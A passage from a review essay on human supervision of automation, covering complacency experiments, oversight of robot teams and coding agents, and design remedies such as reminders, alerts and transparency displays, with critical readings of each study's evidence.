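The students took over at a rate of 0.095, or about one time in ten, compared with 0.173 in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory in which people had no ball to follow. Mangalindan and Srivastava suggest that dividing attention between two tasks may explain the drop. But the two rates come from separate studies, so differences between the participants or procedures could also explain it. A much better test would include a control group of students who supervised the robot without following the ball.

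It is also unclear whether fewer interventions meant worse oversight. The experiment awarded 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, took away 4 when it failed alone, and gave nothing when the student took over. In a hard trial, leaving the robot to work was worth

0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points

on average. Someone who saw no particular sign of trouble therefore did better by leaving it alone. Taking over was worthwhile only if the chance of failure was above 3/7, or 43 per cent, and in fact a little higher, because it also cost the student the points for the ball. Some of the interventions that disappeared may have been needless ones. The overall rate cannot show how many, because a robot that a student has taken over no longer has a chance to fail.

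The students also rated their trust in the robot after every trial, on an 11-point scale. Their average rating was 7.4 after the robot succeeded, 7.0 after it asked for help, 6.6 after it failed and 6.2 after they took over. People probably take over when they already trust the robot less, so the lower rating after takeovers does not necessarily mean that taking over reduces trust.

Mangalindan and Srivastava then modelled when students would leave the robot alone. For hard trials, they estimated the probability as

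P = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.20T + 0.40G − 2.7))

where T is trust and G is engagement in the ball task, which is roughly the score from the previous trial divided by ten. A student with a trust of 7 and an engagement of 9 leaves the robot alone 91 per cent of the time. If engagement falls to 5, the figure is 67 per cent. If trust falls to 5 and engagement stays at 9, it is 87 per cent. In easy trials it is about 99 per cent in all of these cases.

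The researchers think students who did badly at the ball task were watching the robot, and so were more inclined to step in. That fits a trade-off between the two tasks, but the researchers did not record where the students looked. Their model also uses one equation for everyone, so a few students who generally watched the robot closely and neglected the ball could produce the same relation without anyone shifting attention from trial to trial.

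The researchers used the model to decide when the robot should ask for help, and tested this on five more people. These people took over from the robot 16 times in 150 trials, compared with 23 times when the robot never asked, and their median score rose from 57 to 65.75 points. This shows that the method can work, but five participants are too few to tell us much about how large the benefit would be.

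### Failures that the automation leaves behind

A delivery robot that gets stuck will often free itself. The supervisor has to notice the occasional one that doesn't, while her other tasks give her a constant reason to look away. Psychologists studied this situation decades ago in simulated cockpits, in research on automation-induced complacency.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults steer to keep a target centred and pump fuel between tanks, both by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges. A gauge's pointer drifted off centre 16 times in every 10 minutes. Usually the computer detected the problem, lit a red warning and corrected it within 4 seconds. When the computer missed the problem, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

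For half of the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some of them, and 9 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. The researchers expected people to stop questioning the automation when its reliability was constant, even if it caught only 9.

In the first 10-minute block, people with steady automation and people with changing automation did not differ reliably. In all 11 later blocks, those with steady automation detected fewer of the malfunctions that the computer had missed. Those with changing automation detected more than 80 per cent after the fourth block. Among people with steady automation, those with the better computer did no worse than those with the poorer one. For the last 20 minutes the computer stopped detecting anything. The people used to steady automation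 then improved, but they still detected fewer malfunctions than the others.

These people were all doing two other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report what seems to be the same experiment, along with a comparison in which people only monitored the gauges. Those people detected the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed. So the problem arose only when the automation's reliability was steady and people had other work to do.

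This may be the most worrying result for the supervisor. With the other tasks present, the difference emerged after about 20 minutes. An experiment with two-minute sessions and frequent faults, like the one by Dahiya and colleagues, could not have detected it.

Another experiment in the 1992 report shows a more ordinary kind of interference. Parasuraman and colleagues had people watch the gauges themselves while a computer took over either the steering or the fuel for 10 minutes at a time. During those periods, people responded to the gauges faster, and possibly more accurately (p < .06). The benefit faded with practice, which suggests that the extra manual task had become less of a burden. Practice may reduce the competition between two tasks, while the tendency to stop checking reliable automation grows over the same period. A supervisor in her third month might easily handle a review and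 the map together, yet be more likely than when she started to miss the robot that fails to free itself.

### Were they looking too little?

Calling people complacent implies that they should have looked more often. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper about a complacency questionnaire, counts people as complacent when they monitor less often than they should and this leads to failures in performance. The 1992 report shows only that the people it studied missed malfunctions.

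A person could miss many malfunctions while dividing attention sensibly. Each malfunction stayed on the screen for 10 seconds, so a participant who wanted to see every one had to look at the gauges at least every 10 seconds, or 60 times in a block. With the better computer, the participant would find two malfunctions in those 60 looks. Someone who looked every 20 seconds would find one of the two on average and have more time for the steering. The researchers had also told participants to focus on the steering and the fuel, though they added that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision.

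The best answer to this objection is that the people with changing automation detected far more of the malfunctions, and their steering and fuel management were not measurably worse. If they could find time to look, the others probably could too. A record of where people looked would make this answer stronger. The 1992 report also gives detection rates but not false-alarm rates, so the people with changing automation may have been pressing keys more readily as well as looking more.

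*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often a person in this kind of simulation should look at each task. In its model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. When applied to earlier data, the model gave a higher penalty to the monitoring of people with constant, highly reliable automation. This supports the claim that they were complacent, but the result depends on the penalties the model assigns to a late look and a missed malfunction, which the original participants were not given.

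Later research mostly agrees that the other tasks matter. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Studies agree less about the effect of reliability. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a later experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, whereas the 1992 report found no difference between its two steady levels of reliability. Even with unreliable automation, people in the later experiment detected fewer failures than people who did the whole job by hand. The same paper mentions a study in which people with more trust in the automation monitored it less effectively.

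The gauges are a poor guide to the size of the effect at the delivery site because each malfunction disappeared after 10 seconds and anyone who looked later missed it. A robot that cannot free itself will still be there a minute later, so the supervisor would eventually find it. Her complacency would lead to longer faults more than to missed ones.

### People reviewing software agents

People who supervise software now have a similar job. A coding agent is an AI program that writes and tests code on request, and a person then has to accept or correct the result.

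Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people oversee a single agent when they have no second task. Each of 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The programmers fixed it in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 per cent. In the other 43 cases they handed over faulty code, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor's confidence is evidently a poor measure of her oversight compared with planted faults.

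Detection ranged from 8 per cent in one task to 75 per cent in another, depending on the defect, so the 39 per cent figure is not a general rate for code review. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second group had only six people, but the difference is in the same direction as in the gauge experiments, where people monitored less well when they had no reason to doubt the automation.

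Many developers now run several agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who did so regularly, usually with two to four sessions. The developers described overlooking agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer, losing track of which session was doing what, and struggling to resume work after an interruption. Robot operators have the same difficulties. However, the developers' accounts are recollections rather than measurements.

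Long and colleagues also had 16 developers supervise several agents with and without a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. With the dashboard, the developers completed 63 per cent more tickets (small programming jobs) and supervised one more agent at their busiest. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. Both conditions involved several agents, so the comparison does not show how adding a second agent affects the review of the first.

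The effect of a second task on the quality of oversight has to be inferred for now. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a hidden defect spent 62 per cent of their time on the task not typing, compared with 43 per cent for people who missed it. They also took almost twice as long, 10.8 minutes instead of 5.8, though some of that time must have gone on the repair. If they used the pauses to read and think, a second agent's requests would probably take up that time, because a developer who has stopped typing looks free to answer.

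## What reduces the interference?

Remedies for interference often have side effects. A helpful message, for example, can interrupt a developer who has paused to think. Each remedy also helps with only one step of the work. A reminder about the gate helps the supervisor remember the call but does not help her find her place in robot 3's plan afterwards.

Researchers have tested some remedies with robot teams and others only elsewhere.

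| Step | Remedy | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering | Notes and timed reminders | word tasks, simulated air traffic control, simulated flight |
| Noticing | Alarms for failed robots | simulated robot teams |
| Noticing | Moving a task from sight to sound | one real robot, one or two simulated aircraft |
| Noticing | Letting the machine carry out each movement | one simulated robot arm |
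| Switching | Prompts to move on | simulated robot teams |
| Resuming | Warnings and pauses before an interruption | computer planning tasks, exam questions |
| Reviewing | Showing what the automation is doing and why | teams of unmanned vehicles, single robots, nuclear control rooms, cars |

### Remembering: a note or an alert

Intention offloading means storing an intention outside one's head. For example, the supervisor could stick a note reading "robot 5 docks: call the gate" to her screen, or set the software to flash the same words when the robot arrives.

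Two air-traffic studies suggest that the alert would help her more. Loft, Smith and Bhaskara (2009), in *Designing memory aids to facilitate intentions to deviate from routine*, asked people to press a different key from the usual one when they accepted certain aircraft into their sector. People who had the instruction constantly on the screen forgot it as often as people with no reminder. People forgot less often when a reminder flashed at the moment they needed it.

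Loft, Smith and Bhaskara (2011), in *Prospective memory in an air traffic control simulation*, repeated the comparison in two further experiments and also measured performance on the other tasks, accepting aircraft and detecting conflicts. The flashing reminder reduced both forgetting and the prospective memory task's interference with those tasks. Reminders that did not signal when the target aircraft was present were no better than no reminder.

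The researchers had predicted this because a reminder that is always visible doesn't show when to act. The supervisor's note looks the same at noon, when robot 5 is across the site, as it does at three, when the robot reaches the dock. She still has to watch for the robot herself. The alert appears only when the call is due, so she can stop checking the dock. This probably explains why the flashing reminder also helped with the other tasks.

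However, permanent notes help in simpler tasks. Peper, Alakbarova and Ball (2022), in *Benefits From Prospective Memory Offloading Depend on Memory Load and Reminder Type*, had students count the syllables in words and respond differently to certain target words. In three experiments, a list at the top of the screen improved prospective memory accuracy, and it helped more when the intention was harder to remember, for example with four targets instead of one. The list did not make students slower or less accurate at counting syllables.

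A fourth experiment gave each target its own action. A list of targets with their actions helped, but a list of only the targets or only the actions did not. A note with just "gate" or "robot 5" on it might therefore be useless to the supervisor.

The effect of memory load is less certain than the benefit of the list itself. Peper and colleagues had run three earlier experiments comparing four or five targets with eight or ten. Reminders helped in those experiments too, but no more with eight or ten targets than with four or five. The researchers decided afterwards that four targets had already been a heavy load. They may be right, but they chose to compare one target with four after the earlier comparison had not shown a greater benefit at higher load.

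A permanent note may work for words and not for aircraft partly because the displays differ. In the word task, people look at one word at a time with the list just above it, whereas a controller's eyes move around a screen full of aircraft. People may also stop noticing a note that never changes. Another difference may be what people forget. Vortac, Edwards and Manning (1995), in *Functions of External Cues in Prospective Memory*, distinguish cues that trigger an action from cues that help people remember what the action was. They studied the second kind in an air-traffic task, and the reminders worked as long as people could see them at the moment of action, even if the reminders had been visible throughout. A note may therefore be enough for a supervisor who sees robot 5 dock but can't recall which gate to call. If she doesn't notice that the robot has docked, she needs the alert.

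People in air-traffic studies still forgot important tasks about 20 per cent of the time even with aids such as sticky notes or typed reminders, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Research Offers Clues to Preventing Human Error*.

### What reminders cost

A reminder may not stop the supervisor from thinking about the intention. Dupre et al. (2023), in *The role of offloading intentions on future‑oriented thinking*, gave people an intention that applied only in the second of two blocks of work. Those who knew the instruction would be on the screen in that block remembered better when the time came, but during the first block they thought about the intention as often as people who would have no reminder. So the supervisor might set an alert for a three o'clock task and still think about it all morning.

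Experience with the reminder may change this. *Reducing prospective memory error and costs in simulated air traffic control* (2016) describes tests of extended practice, reminders combined with practice, and reminders combined with instructions that made the task seem less like a memory task. People changed how they divided their attention after using reliable reminders for a while, or when the instructions suggested they had nothing to remember. A new alert may therefore free less of the supervisor's attention in its first week than later.

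By then she may depend on the alert. If the software fails to recognise robot 5's arrival, she could be more likely to forget the call than if she had never had an alert. Suppose she forgets 30 per cent of calls unaided, 5 per cent when an alert works and 60 per cent when she relies on an alert that fails. If alerts fail one time in ten, she forgets 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 10.5 per cent of calls. This is much better than 30 per cent, but the alert failed in more than half of the cases where she still forgets. A site should therefore not use alerts as the only safeguard for the calls that matter most.

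Reminders also take time to set up, and people do not always judge well when they need one. *Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity Predict Benefits to Memory* (Ball et al., 2022) cites studies in which people were generally underconfident in their memory and set more reminders when the task was harder or when they trusted their memory less. An underconfident supervisor could spend time on alerts for calls she would have remembered anyway.

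The thesis *Effects of Offloading on Concurrent Prospective Memory Tasks* suggests that a reminder for one intention can worsen memory for another that has no reminder, and can deprive people of practice that would have strengthened their memory. If the software announces robot 5's arrival but not a second robot's, the supervisor might come to expect an announcement for both.

An alert can also interrupt more important work. Whitlow (2015), in *Memory Aids to Improve Follow-Through on Intentions in Complex Task Environments*, tried to limit interruptions by giving reminders only when they were most useful. People handled several tasks in a simulated cockpit and had to remember 12 actions, such as calling air traffic control at 10,000 feet. Reminders helped more with difficult intentions than with easy ones, but the extra benefit was too small to justify reminding people only about the difficult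 ones. In a later experiment, reminders helped substantially at both low and high workload. Whitlow recommends giving reminders according to how busy the person is, based partly on drawbacks he measured and partly on ones he considered likely, such as complacency.

An easier remedy is to simplify the intention. In *Varying the Complexity of the Prospective Memory Decision Process*, people in an air-traffic simulation made more PM errors when the target aircraft could meet either of two conditions than when there was only one. They were also slower to accept aircraft and detect conflicts when there were two conditions. "Call when robot 5 docks" should therefore cause fewer errors and delays than "call when robot 5 docks or any robot arrives with medicine". The drawback is that somebody else may have to look out for the medicine.

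### Noticing: from sight to sound

When two tasks both require vision, multiple-resource theory predicts that presenting one of them through sound will help. The pilots described earlier noticed failed gauges much faster with an audible alarm. But the alarm was a brief signal about a single event, and the prediction may not hold for a whole task.

*Investigation of Multiple Resource Theory Design Principles on Robot Teleoperation* (Han, Norton and colleagues, 2021) tested these principles with a real robot. Eleven people, eight of them police, fire or other emergency workers, drove the robot through rooms and hallways to find four hidden "threats". An aid pointed towards a nearby threat with either a yellow line on the display or a pinging sound from the threat's direction. Every 30 seconds the drivers also received five directions, such as "up" and "left", as on-screen text or speech, and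 had to repeat them on the controller.

Each person worked with all four combinations. If the theory applied, they should have done best when one task used sight and the other sound. Instead, they took about 8 minutes to clear the area in every condition, and the conditions did not differ reliably in how quickly people found each threat, how often the robot hit something or how demanding people found the work. An overall test of how accurately they repeated the directions gave p = .044, but no two conditions differed reliably after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

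This is weak evidence against the theory. With 11 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and most drivers found all four threats, so the number found had little room to improve. Using sound also removed only some of the competition. The drivers still had to watch the camera picture to steer, remember the directions, and enter them with the same hands that drove the robot.

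Designers should distinguish sound alerts from continuous sound. Han and colleagues cite several studies in which people responded faster to sounds than to visual alerts, and another in which combining sight, sound and touch made performance worse. Speech may also interfere with remembering a deferred intention, since repeating a text aloud made people forget more in the experiment by Stone and colleagues. A supervisor who listens to spoken status reports all day might keep watching the map but forget about the gate.

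The best evidence that alerts help people supervise robot teams comes from Lewis and colleagues, whose operators reached failed robots sooner when they had a visual alarm panel. Clearer fault displays also helped the drone operators who had to make repeated health checks.

### Letting the robot arm do the moving

Designers can also make the competing task need less attention. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which 16 people collected rocks with a robot arm on a simulated Moon. In one mode, they steered the arm with a joystick. In the other, they looked at a rock and pressed a button to confirm it, and the arm picked it up by itself. They chose where to put it down in the same way. The button prevented the arm from reaching for everything they happened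 to look at.

In some conditions, participants also answered spoken alerts every 8 to 15 seconds. The routine alert was a connection test that they only had to acknowledge. In the emergency condition, they had to press one button for low oxygen and another for high temperature. They placed rocks either anywhere on a 30-centimetre platform or in one particular 10-centimetre square.

With the joystick they took 47.7 seconds per rock, and with gaze 18.4. The table shows the dual-task cost of answering alerts.

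| | Joystick | Gaze | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole platform, routine alerts | 12.1% | 1.7% | .118 |
| Whole platform, emergency alerts | 20.2% | 7.1% | .118 |
| Small square, routine alerts | 11.9% | 1.0% | .101 |
| Small square, emergency alerts | 2.7% | 1.2% | .632 |

The average slowdown was smaller with gaze in every row, but none of the four differences was reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. In a model that combined all the conditions, alerts slowed people proportionally less with gaze (p = .020). This is some evidence of an overall benefit, but it doesn't show which conditions benefit. For emergency alerts with the small square, the observed difference was only 1.5 percentage points.

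People answered alerts about as accurately with gaze control as with the joystick, and there was no detectable difference in speed. Routine alerts took 1.42 seconds in both modes. Emergency alerts took 1.54 seconds with gaze and 1.67 with the joystick, a gap that could be chance. The evidence therefore supports the claim that gaze control disrupts the arm task less, but not that it improves monitoring.

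The system's name may also overstate the role of gaze. The two modes differed both in how people chose a target and in who moved the arm, and He and colleagues say they compared the modes as a whole. An arm that moves by itself keeps moving while the person answers an alert, whereas a joystick-controlled arm may stop. Choosing targets with a mouse instead of gaze might therefore have reduced the interference just as much.

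Gaze was less precise than the joystick when the target was the small square. People misplaced 18 of 144 rocks using gaze and 9 of 144 using the joystick. When the target was the whole platform, they never missed in either mode. Participants rated the workload much lower with gaze (18 out of 100) than with the joystick (33). The researchers suggest letting the operator take over for the final adjustment, but they did not test this.

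A supervisor of delivery robots already delegates the driving, so she would have less to gain than someone steering with a joystick. The experiment also used a single arm in a simulator that supplied the exact position of every rock. If a real system misidentified targets, checking its choices could take up some of the attention the system had saved.

### Switching: waiting for a break

A request should disrupt the supervisor less if it arrives just after she has approved a plan than if it arrives while she is still comparing routes, because she then has no unfinished goal to recall later.

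Waiting for a break keeps the other robot waiting, though. Suppose the supervisor has r seconds left on robot 3's plan when robot 6 asks for help. Robot 6 needs S seconds, and if she leaves robot 3's plan she will need an extra L seconds to resume it. If she finishes first, robot 3 is ready after r seconds and robot 6 after r + S. If she switches at once, robot 6 is ready after S seconds and robot 3 after S + r + L. Adding up the two robots' times in each case, finishing first is better when

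r < S + L

With S at 15 seconds and L at 5, the software should hold the request if she has less than 20 seconds left. But if a second of delay to robot 6 does four times as much harm, perhaps because it is blocking a crossing, the limit falls to (15 + 5)/4 = 5 seconds. Software that always waited for a break would then be wrong to hold the request when she had more than 5 seconds left.

In the closest test with robot teams, an experiment by Gao and colleagues, people with their own robots marked victims sooner, on average, when the system suggested moving on than when it forced them to switch. This fits the idea that people should choose their own stopping point, but the forced switches sent people to random robots, and the timer did not detect breaks in the task.

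Some deferred intentions, such as calling the gate after closing robot 3's plan, are due during a break between tasks, exactly when the software would classify the supervisor as free. A new request at that moment could displace the call. The officers in McGuire and Gutzwiller's experiment had no such request, and they still forgot about 40 per cent of the room numbers they were meant to state between tasks. Designers could leave a few seconds empty after each review, though this would make the next robot wait.

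### Resuming: warnings and markers

When an interruption can't wait for a break in the supervisor's work, a warning might help her return to that work afterwards. According to Altmann and Trafton's theory, the warning gives her time to link her goal to a cue she will see again.

In 2003, Trafton and colleagues gave one group an 8-second warning before each interruption and another group none. People with the warning prepared more, judging by what they said aloud, and resumed the interrupted task faster. But people without it got faster at resuming with practice, so part of the warning's benefit may last only until people get used to being interrupted.

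The later tank experiment gave only partial support, because seeing the display helped reliably only when people had 8 seconds of warning. But in Dodhia and Dismukes's experiment, a 4-second pause was enough to help people remember to return to their exam questions. These results need not conflict, because remembering that something is unfinished may take less preparation than remembering exactly what to do next.

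If an 8-second warning only helps the supervisor return to her task faster, it delays the robots by more time than it saves her. In the tank experiment, an interruption added about 2 seconds to the time before the next click, so a warning could save roughly that much at best. With 30 requests an hour, it would save her up to a minute and add 4 minutes of waiting across the robots. She can keep working during the 8 seconds, but robot 6 is still stuck. The case for a warning is much stronger if it stops her from forgetting robot 3 altogether.

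The software could highlight the stretch of route she was checking when she left, which would mark her place without delaying anyone. According to the theory, she would need to see the highlight both before leaving and when she returns. The tank experiment does not show how well this works, because the researchers deliberately removed such markers.

Markers should work better for plans than for moving robots, because cues that change during an interruption can make a task harder to resume, as Hodgetts and Jones found. A highlight on robot 3's route stays valid while the robot waits for approval, but a ring around robot 6 on the map may be in the wrong place 40 seconds later. For robot 6, a short message such as "check that it crossed the footbridge" would be more useful, together with a record of what the robot had done since. The message would also remind the supervisor that something is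 unfinished. In Dodhia and Dismukes's experiment, a message announcing the end of the interruption helped more than the pause did.

### Reviewing: do explanations help?

When robot 3 proposes a detour, the supervisor can judge the proposal faster if her display shows that the usual path is flooded. Engineers use the term "agent transparency" for showing what an automated system is doing, why, and the predicted result. However, this gives the supervisor more to read.

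van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments that compared displays with more and less of this information. In six of them, people had to judge the automation's proposals, much as our supervisor does. Some chose between plans for defending a base with unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air, so this part of the evidence does include robot teams.

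Three studies found that people accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones. Improvement in both suggests greater sensitivity, not just a change in bias. None of the studies in this group found a change in workload, whether they measured it with ratings, a secondary task or eye movements.

It is less clear whether explanations save time. Among the studies of proposals, two found that explanations made responses faster, one found that they made them slower and one found no difference. If an explanation makes the supervisor's reviews more accurate but 5 seconds longer, she has less time for the map, and a study that scored only the reviews would not measure that effect.

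Explanations may also discourage checking. In one experiment, airline pilots acting as ground operators verified recommended diversions less often when the system was more transparent. They may have needed fewer checks because the display already gave them the information they needed. But they may instead have read the reasons and stopped looking for errors, in which case a persuasive explanation of a bad plan could do more harm than no explanation. The number of checks alone doesn't show which happened.

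When people supervised automation and could step in, transparency mostly improved performance and sometimes lowered workload. The main exception was one experiment in a series with licensed nuclear operators. In other experiments in the series, operators responded faster and detected more problems when their displays placed information beside the relevant components, with spoken messages added in one experiment. The exception used separate displays to show the activities of an automated system that ran the whole plant. Operators with these displays detected fewer deviations and checked less of the system's information than operators without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators had trouble watching the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away.

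The third experiment changed both the type of automation and the position of the information, so it does not prove that separate displays caused the harm. The result is still a good reason to put robot 3's explanation on the robot's route instead of in another window, which would require one more switch to read.

Evidence is limited for people who only watched the automation. Only one of the six experiments with such participants measured situation awareness, workload and performance together, and it found no effect on any of the three. Of the review's 17 experiments, 12 used people without professional experience of the task, and some had as few as 10 participants. The review's measures also do not include prospective memory, so they cannot show whether a supervisor who reads a clear explanation of the detour is more likely to remember the gate.
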